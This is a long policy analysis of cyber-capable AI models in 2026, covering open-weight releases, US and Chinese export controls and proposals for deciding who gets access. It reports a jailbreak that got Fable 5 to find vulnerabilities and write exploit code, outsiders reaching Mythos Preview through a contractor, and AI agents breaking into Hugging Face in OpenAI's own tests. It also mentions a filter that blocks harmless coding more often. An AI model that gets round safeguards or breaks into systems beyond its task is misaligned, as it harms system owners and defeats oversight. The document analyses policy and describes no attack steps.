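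There is weaker evidence on how many of these flaws attackers used. Lambert says reported break-ins rose but gives no count, and such reports tend to rise when many people are looking for break-ins. The Binance incident is the clearest example of damage, but he notes that thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for as long as those companies have existed. He writes that the predicted chaos had so far been limited to those who run large digital products; hospitals and power grids had not shut down.

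Linking any of this to open weights is even harder. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The security firm CrowdStrike has reported attacks using DeepSeek in 14 countries. DeepSeek hosts its models as well as publishing their weights, so the attackers did not necessarily need to download them, and their use of a model doesn't show that they would have failed without it. The best-documented AI break-in of the year, at Hugging Face, came from closed models in OpenAI's own tests.

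The last comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because we should expect to find little evidence of harm from open weights whether or not there is much harm. OpenAI could eventually establish what its agents had done because it had records of them. When a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, no provider has a log, and the victim sees only an exploit that could have come from a person, a closed model or an open one. The victim's own logs might show commands arriving faster than a person could type them, which would suggest that the attacker used a model but not which one.

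### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been fine

Lambert had been thinking about this since the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In his April essay, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a blessing that open-weight models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce closed models' abilities, because the delay left time to watch the frontier while allowing a useful open ecosystem to survive. He also expected cost to limit the danger by keeping better tools from teenagers, though not from strong attackers. He guessed that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and need about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at something like $10,000 a day.

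He hedged all of this, saying he did not know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos Preview or how bad the world's software was. He allowed that cyber misuse might be the point beyond which publishing a model became morally grey. He was also more hopeful about open-weight models keeping up in coding than in other fields.

He was right about coding, to a degree that undermined his other expectations. The delay for building exploits was under five months. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess for Mythos Preview, and Flash has 321 billion. The full model is still too big for an ordinary computer, but a criminal group can rent enough computing power to run it.

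In the autumn, a little over a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert went further. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that was supposed to be so dangerous, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights in April, he said, there would have been more incidents, which would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble, but the world would have been "more or less fine". Those who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a testable prediction, and he expected it to fail soon.

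That argument has two problems. A month is very little time, because criminals need to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. The bigger problem is that GLM-5.3 was released after browser makers, banks and cloud companies had spent the spring and summer repairing their systems with restricted models. If Mythos Preview had been released openly in April, the same software would not yet have been repaired. A quiet September can't show that the head start was unnecessary, because we would see the same thing if the head start had worked.

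Lambert could fairly answer that a lot of software was still unrepaired in September. Maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported, and the owners of old hospital equipment had mostly done nothing. If those systems survived the arrival of GLM-5.3, they might also have survived an open Mythos Preview. This argument holds only if attackers had tried to exploit them by then, and nobody knows how many had.

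Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after Black October had brought him much criticism. To check whether he had been fair to his opponents, he collected what they had said in April. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that the model in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned of severe fallout for economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert thought closer to reasonable.

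Lambert kept his main claim but conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced to make expensive changes to how it works, and he gave more credit to the people who had soberly predicted a new period of instability. He decided that whether "fine" was the right word for this depended on how much trouble one had been expecting. He took the overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since people were patching what they found.

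This is an honest revision, and it lets evidence settle some of the dispute. Neither side described in advance the wide range of outcomes between expensive upheaval and failing public infrastructure. A forecast of how many hospitals would have to turn patients away because of attacks over the following year, for example, would have been more useful than "disaster" or "fine".

### Saxe's case for wide release

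Saxe reaches a similar conclusion to Lambert's, mainly by arguing that defenders gain more from better models than attackers do. He holds that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation it wants, as anyone who has paid for a penetration test knows, so a better model helps such attackers little. Defenders are losing, so they have much more room to improve and a strong reason to adopt the new tools quickly. He adds that criminals have had AI capable of writing convincing scam messages for years without transforming their business, and that reports from the big AI companies and the British cyber agency showed AI mostly helping with existing methods.

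In June, Saxe had argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that refusals, release rules and passing security questions to a weaker model also hinder start-ups and independent researchers who would otherwise build things for defenders.

His argument for American open weights is mostly about China. If American companies leave that market, he writes, the democracies could end up running most of their AI on models under Beijing's indirect control, and those models would be carrying out commands on the servers that run their societies. He thinks this danger far outweighs the help American weights would give attackers. He also thinks the spread of the technology can't be stopped, because stopping it would require Washington and Beijing to cooperate in a way they have not managed on anything else. Uren read a warning that month from the cyber agencies of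 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that the spread can't be stopped.

Saxe wrote on 1 July, eight weeks before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The open-weight models that attackers had then could not regularly build full exploits, so the lack of a disaster by then is good evidence about those models but tells us little about later ones. Much of the reporting he relies on also comes from companies that watch for misuse of their own services, which can't see what happens on private machines.

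His point about skilled attackers leaves out the unskilled ones. A state agency may gain little from GLM-5.3, but a small gang that could never afford an exploit developer can now, with some patience, get an exploit for $20, or for $1,000 if the target is up to date. Such gangs far outnumber state agencies, and they are the ones that attack hospitals and schools.

Saxe is surely right that what matters is who adopts a capability and how fast. The most serious difficulty is that attackers can act on a new model faster than defenders can. An attacker can use it on the day he downloads it, while a defender has to find the flaw, fix it, ship the fix and wait for people to install it. Saxe's list of what defenders should clean up includes forgotten administrator pages, logins without two-factor authentication and software with old, known flaws. None of these problems required a frontier model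 to fix. They remain because organisations are slow, and a better model won't change that soon.

This reply counts much more against open weights than against wide access to closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways round the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safeguards on closed models fail too, then, but the developers can repair them and shut out an abuser. In the same article, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answers that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated. Delangue's claim is true of a bank with a good security team, but such a system can't protect the hospital workstation until somebody installs it.

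The reply doesn't address the argument about China. A company that wants to run a model on its own servers in late 2026 will quite likely choose a Chinese one, and Saxe is right that this carries its own risk. But the company needs a model that is good at running servers, and a developer would have to find out whether it can publish one that isn't also good at building exploits. Z.ai's experience is discouraging, if its model's cyber skills really did come from training for code. The argument's premise is also becoming less certain. China has drafted an export ban and some of its developers have become more cautious, so an American company deciding in November whether to publish weights could no longer be sure that a Chinese rival would publish something better the next month. However, GLM-5.3 and its smaller version have already been downloaded several hundred thousand times, and nobody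 can recall those copies.

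## June to December 2026: governments begin to decide who gets access

The American government was influencing who could use Mythos Preview months before open-weight models matched it. In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to the 50 or so organisations that already had the model. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, citing security and computing capacity.

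The security objection is easy to understand, since every new holder brings more accounts to steal, and outsiders had already reached the model through one of Anthropic's suppliers. On capacity, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that the AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model, so officials may have worried about having to share capacity. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) carried a statement from Anthropic that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government. Five weeks later, with the government by then informally taking part in admissions, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as officials had objected to.

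### The June executive order

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced that expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order deals with both new models and defending computer systems.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber skills and after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing,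 publishing or releasing a model.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump walked away in May from a draft that allowed 90 days, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a new law or existing legal authority, and that the order invokes no such authority.

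A 30-day government review can take up a substantial part of a head start. If a review had delayed Mythos Preview by 30 days and Z.ai had still published GLM-5.3 when it did, Anthropic's partners would have had a head start of 110 days instead of 140. A developer can recover some of that time by doing its own safety testing during the review.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings, decide which repairs matter most and help distribute patches. The coordination is meant to prevent duplicated work, which is a real problem, since Anthropic alone had reported many flaws twice. The clearinghouse could also help the workstation maker in the image-library example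 if somebody there knew that the product contained the library, but the two volunteers would still have to write the fix.

CISA was to help states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order created no fund for this, but told budget officials to look for money in existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

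### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

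The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic is an interested party, though it also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

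Most of the people who lost access were not seen as a threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a security advisory firm, says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the halt would cut short companies' early experiments in using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and try new ways of working.

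Access came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved American organisations, with talks under way about the rest |

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. It promised government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to join the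 Treasury's clearinghouse. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But several of the promises went beyond what the executive order called for, and Anthropic made them just after the government had shown it could shut down the company's best product.

The company had other reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would not like the risk of officials turning its models off again. Bove also cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

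### Is a prompt an export?

Commerce can send an individual company a letter requiring a licence for a particular export. For this letter, Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, argues that much of this is new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The military-intelligence rule also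 concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to all foreigners.

Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so much depends on what counts as a release. A person who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the likely objection that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. It compares this to recovering source code from a compiled program, which engineers can sometimes do with difficulty. The rules still do not count giving a foreigner the compiled program inside the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, access to a model does not seem to become a release just because users could laboriously copy its abilities.

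Members of Congress raised similar doubts in a letter of 18 June, asking whether Commerce had followed the required public notice process and what facts supported its finding about military intelligence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. It could try the same theory again, because a company given 90 minutes to comply has to obey before it can challenge the order.

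### Saxe's criticism and the case for the ban

Saxe called the ban disastrous. He argues that attackers were never short of zero-days. If they had been, AI tools would have caused a surge in break-ins, and defenders would have seen some of them, because an intruder who does anything useful on a network sometimes gets noticed. Defenders are short of labour, and Saxe hopes that each human security engineer may eventually have a hundred AI agents to find and repair problems. He thinks the products that make this possible will come from thousands of engineers, students and hobbyists experimenting with the best models. He partly blames policy meetings full of think-tank analysts, AI safety researchers and eminent machine-learning scientists who have never defended a network. He says he would support locking a model down if the evidence supported it.

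The absence of a flood is weak evidence about these models, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and its safeguards were supposed to stop most cyber work, while very few attackers could have used any version of Mythos. His point about practical experience fits the episode better. If Anthropic's tests are right, a competent security engineer could have tried the same vulnerabilities on a few older models and found that the jailbreak added very little.

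The government also had a case. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' publicly reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis. Officials also had to act before they knew how much the jailbreak unlocked. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have given any customer a model exceptionally good at building exploits. Losing a model for a few days does less harm to customers than a break-in does to a hospital. Withdrawing the model could also work, because it was closed.

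I would not stretch that case much further than a few days, though, and it covers only Fable 5.

That is long enough for someone to test the jailbreak. Vetted users of Mythos 5 already had a model with fewer safeguards than Fable, so a jailbreak of Fable was no reason to cut them off. Restricting access by nationality was also poorly suited to the danger. A foreign agency could borrow an American's account, and an American ransomware gang would have kept its access while a German hospital lost its own. The Commerce Department presumably chose that rule because export law deals with foreigners.

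Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily someone else could obtain the technique. The first criterion is essentially marginal risk, and the Amazon finding would score low on it. With an agreed scale, officials could at least have asked Anthropic how the finding scored before sending the letter.

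### Rules that few people have read

On 26 June, the day Commerce cleared the first organisations to resume using Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the launch at the White House's request and called the limit a short-term step. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

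The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. OpenAI had agreed to the request, but the government had just shut down a rival's models. People on the right made the same complaint. On 26 June, a post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval.

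The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress piece.

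Outsiders therefore have to infer its scope from the June order, which points to models above a classified threshold of cyber skill. Conner lists which models it covers as a question still open. The answer matters most for open-weight developers, because a closed model can stay with trusted partners for as long as its developer likes, whereas restricting an open-weight model to them only delays its release to everyone. Yet Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when companies previewed the rules, and that a coalition of left and right wants the rules published. Small companies may not know that they need to plan their tests and launch dates around the rules, as large companies that have read them can.

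Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its evaluations are some of the best independent evidence about cyber-capable models. If allied testers have to wait for Washington to finish its review, they will have less time to warn their own hospitals and banks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the American rules to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to secure AI without depending on another state. He notes that within weeks of the order the government had used a "voluntary" system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. Combs asked the State Department whether such measures contradicted Pax Silica, its effort to build AI coalitions with other countries. A representative replied that technological dominance and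 protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", which won't help an allied agency decide whether to rely on an American model.

### China drafts an export ban

American rules about closed models do little to limit open weights, most of which come from China. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". The rules were still a proposal in mid-November, according to Ding and Anderson, but Chinese developers had already begun to change what they released.

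Alibaba withheld its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the cyber capabilities of their Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro models. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from these companies are weaker at cyber offense and better at defense.

Withholding a model's weights is more dependable than leaving offensive material out of its training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving the material out makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, but that no current method removes the risk completely. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it further, and might restore what the developer left out. Z.ai was surprised by how quickly GLM-5.3's cyber skills grew, so a developer may not know how much offensive skill remains. Leaving the material out also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need exploits too.

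Beijing's motives are probably mixed. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, says the government increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. An export ban would keep such a model away from foreign criminals, but also from foreign defenders, and would not stop Chinese agencies from using it. Still, it would apply to Chinese developers before they publish, which American law can't easily do. If China adopts and enforces the ban, it may do more than any other decision to limit what an American ransomware gang can download next year.

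### What American controls can reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The legal case for restricting weights before publication is stronger than it was for restricting Fable 5. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to weights probably releases technology, since the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. But in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put weights on the control list, and the export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. The US government might therefore stop an American company from publishing a model if it used the right authority in time, but it has no comparable power over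 a Chinese company publishing in China.

Copies of GLM-5.3 are already on private machines around the world, so American controls could at most affect the businesses around the model, for example by trying to stop American cloud companies from offering it or by restricting sales of the chips that run it. Such controls would inconvenience a legitimate business far more than a gang with its own computers, much as the encryption controls of the 1990s mostly weakened ordinary customers' browsers.

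House Republicans instead called for American open-weight models in a November report. One argument for such models is Saxe's worry about dependence on Chinese ones. Another is China's draft ban, which may soon leave defenders who depend on open weights with fewer new models. But the ban would also raise the marginal risk of publishing an American model. While Chinese developers release strong models every few months, an American model of similar skill adds little to what attackers already have. If those releases stop, the American model could become the best one an attacker can get. Either way, it would be fairly safe to publish a capable general model that builds exploits no better than GLM-5.3, but not something like GPT-6 Cyber.

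### Is a government a better gatekeeper?

In the spring, critics complained that nobody had elected the people at Anthropic who chose its partners. Government officials answer to voters, courts and legislators, and some of those checks worked in June. Within two weeks of the directive, members of Congress had demanded its legal basis and a customer had challenged it in court. Neither had any obvious way to challenge Anthropic's list of partners. But the public could read the directive only because Bloomberg obtained and published it, and it is hard to make a strong case against a framework without seeing it.

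Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's. Both cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in comments reported by Tom's Hardware that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

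The Center, a critic of the administration, does not want to leave the choice to companies. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to grant that power, along with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, one of the administration's targets, is asking for much the same law. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

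The government's record on speed is uneven. It closed Fable 5 in an evening, then took two weeks to approve the first hundred or so organisations for Mythos 5. The wait for GPT-5.6 was 12 days. Quick action is valuable when a jailbreak is serious, but defenders lose time while officials review a list of names. Companies have been slow too. Anthropic took eight weeks to enlarge Glasswing, partly because the White House objected. By October, however, Anthropic aimed to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days under published criteria, which is easier to plan around than a negotiation between a company and several departments.

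Some government secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's tests would help developers train their models to pass them, and might show adversaries what American officials worry about. Neither reason justifies hiding how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, how long a review may take, or where a rejected applicant can appeal. Excessive secrecy isn't limited to governments, since Anthropic has also kept the names of many partners secret.

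Foreign defenders have more reason to prefer that a company decides who gets access. Governments owe their first duty to their own citizens, and during the suspension American organisations got Mythos 5 back before anyone else. But American organisations also rely on software maintained abroad. If the two volunteers who maintain the image library lived in Portugal, they could not have used either model under the June directive, even though American hospitals depend on their work. A rule that favours American organisations can therefore leave Americans less safe. A company that wants customers everywhere has a commercial reason to avoid this mistake, though it is still subject to its own government's orders.

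The most serious doubt about governments deciding who gets access is that they also break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The NSA, which once kept the EternalBlue exploit to itself, decides which models the framework covers and can be among the first to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own conflicts of interest, but they don't share an intelligence agency's occasional reason to leave a flaw in Linux unrepaired.

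The order puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, which gives some protection against that temptation. But the order doesn't require agencies to report the flaws they find while testing a model early. It also doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which American agencies already use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. The framework may cover this, but until it is published, a software maker can't know whether the NSA will report a flaw found during those 30 days or keep it for its own use.

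## Proposed ways of sharing the models and what they find

By December 2026, people had proposed many arrangements between publishing a model's weights and letting a company or the NSA choose who gets access. Four questions help to compare them: which defenders would benefit, how easily the capability would leak, who decides and who can hold them to account, and whether the arrangement would work before open-weight models catch up. The last condition is hard to meet, because 140 days after Mythos Preview launched, anyone could download a rough equal. An institution that takes two years to set up would be too late for this year's models, though it might be ready for a later one.

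### Published criteria and a right of appeal

Organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access in Glasswing's first two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions complained that the selection criteria weren't public and that there was no documented way to appeal. MindStudio, a software vendor, made the same objections to informal government licensing and added that the outcome depends on who holds the relevant post.

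The proposed remedy follows ordinary administrative practice. A developer would publish who qualifies and what evidence they need, give each applicant a decision with reasons by a stated date, and have any refusal reviewed by someone who took no part in it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) similarly calls on governments to publish criteria for any restriction, consult allies beforehand, and provide remedies for the countries it cuts off.

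Since October, Anthropic has done the first half of this. A small testing firm with none of the usual accreditations can get Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The firm has to show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays. Applicants who qualify for the lowest tier can use it while they wait.

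A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. This helps someone who sent the wrong document, but not someone who thinks Anthropic misapplied its rule, because Anthropic also decides the second application. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An outside reviewer would add little work, since they would see only disputed cases. Impostors can, however, use published criteria to work out what to forge, which is presumably why Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry.

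*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that a company publish a map of who is responsible for which decisions and a register of those decisions. This is another step a company can take alone. Competitors would learn how the company governs itself but not how its models work. If the register counted refusals by country and type of applicant, outsiders could soon see whether a rule was excluding, for example, volunteers.

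### An outside body that admits users

Even if a company publishes its admission criteria, it still decides what they are. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over Glasswing's work. In a more ambitious version, an outside body would write the criteria under a regulator answerable to elected governments. Public testers such as AISI would have guaranteed access to the newest models and could ask the regulator to delay a general release until defences had caught up. A defender could apply once to use several companies' models.

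The main argument for such a body is that choosing who gets defended first is a political decision, even when the criterion sounds technical. Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said in April that all relevant institutions should have access, to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A company that agreed with him would have to rank a German bank against an American power company. If it favoured democracies instead, it would have to decide which countries qualify, and whether to cut off a partner whose government stops holding fair elections. Anthropic's staff have no particular authority to make these decisions.

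An international body might have the authority but be unable to agree, since some of the governments in dispute would sit on it. The Wassenaar members needed four years to agree on one set of exemptions. Nobody has built an admission body for cyber-capable models. The nearest thing is Anthropic and the US government's joint review of applicants for Specialized Access, which has no target date for decisions. A shared list would also make mistakes more harmful, because one bad approval could give access to several models. A small body that only heard appeals would be much quicker to set up, and could take on more duties later.

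### Paid access for researchers

In the April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie called for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They reasoned that a model does best on code that resembles its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and is probably weaker on medical devices, factory controls and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the expertise the model lacks, so defenders with the same expertise should have access to the model too.

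The essay doesn't say how to organise this. A fund could invite proposals, check each laboratory's security, pay for named researchers to use a hosted model, and require them to report flaws to the software's maker. One of the blog's readers objected that the essay ignored the risk of wider distribution, and asked what would happen when professors shared the model with their graduate students. The worry is fair, since outsiders got into Mythos Preview with the help of one contractor's access. Individual accounts that the developer can monitor and close would reduce the risk but not remove it.

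Developers have offered plenty of money to defenders, but mostly not to the kinds Schneier and Lie had in mind. OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits in September, according to *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* describes a December programme with Amazon's cloud business that gives eligible customers in essential services $50,000 each, to spend by 31 March 2027. The $25 million is enough for 500 organisations. Each $50,000 would pay for finding about 39 exploitable flaws in Linux, at the price OpenAI paid per flaw. A university group that studies insulin pumps is closer to what Schneier and Lie meant, and could do a lot with the same amount.

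### Audits and aggregate results

Schneier and Lie also want internationally coordinated independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. An auditor would run the model on agreed code with a fixed budget, have people check a random sample of everything it reported, and publish the rate of false alarms, the number of working exploits and the cost of each. The auditor could do this without disclosing any individual flaw. The sample has to come from the model's raw output, because the reports Anthropic's contractors checked don't show how many worthless ones had already been discarded.

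A November report by ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, is a partial precedent. The agencies reviewed 27 software projects using several developers' models. According to OpenAI, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 potential issues they assessed. This result is encouraging and comes from public agencies, but it covers only issues that maintainers assessed, so it too leaves out discarded reports.

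*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can prevent others from reproducing defensive results. Guaranteeing auditors access would partly solve this. RUSI adds that outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks as models grow more sophisticated. AISI had tested Mythos Preview twice by the end of May, so audits can be quick when the testers already have a relationship with the developer. Mandatory audits would require legislation. Audits don't protect anyone directly, but every other proposal depends on someone knowing what the model can do.

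### Weights released in stages

A year before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argued that developers should stop treating release as a choice between open and closed. All three worked at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Public AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity define dangerous thresholds and ways to test for them.
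2. The developer tests the model before release and sets out the evidence that releasing it would be safe enough.
3. If the model is below the thresholds, the developer publishes the weights.
4. If it is above them but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers may download it, much as UK Biobank gives medical data to approved scientists. Others can experiment in a sandbox, where they use the model without getting its weights.
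5. If no tier is safe, the developer doesn't release the model.

The fourth step is the weak one for cyber-capable models. A credentialed researcher who downloads the weights has a complete working copy, and if it leaks, the developer can't recall it. A sandbox avoids this but loses most of the benefits of open weights. Özcan and colleagues hope that technical safeguards, such as training a model to resist tampering or removing dangerous knowledge from it, might eventually help, but they describe these methods as early-stage.

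Another problem is that some developers won't take part. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company thought might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an open-weight model with few constraints that scored higher on general benchmarks. Z.ai's 11-day delay in August resembled a staged release, with selected partners getting access first, but no outside institute set a threshold that could have stopped the release. China's draft export ban might bind the developers who matter most, but it would do so by excluding foreigners rather than by testing for safety.

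By contrast, industry groups have defended open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In a July letter described by Woodward and Rogoyski, the Little Tech Association made a more specific proposal for safeguards on how people use powerful models rather than on publication. It pointed out that most users of the largest open-weight models rent them from cloud companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so safeguards at cloud companies would cover many casual users. A gang that rents bare machines under a false name would be harder to catch, and smaller models such as GLM-5.3-Flash need less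 hardware.

### Findings instead of models

Someone with a model can search other people's software for vulnerabilities and send them only the results, through coordinated disclosure. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to coordinate such work in the United States. Security products can also give paying customers the results without giving them the model. Anthropic now accepts applications for products that return only results, such as patches, and for services whose staff use the model and hand over finished work. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

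Public agencies are promising middlemen because they can search software that matters to their own countries, whether or not it matters to Anthropic's partners. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four have fixes. CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's router fixes prevented attacks the agency had already observed. These agencies answer to European governments but depend on an American company for the model.

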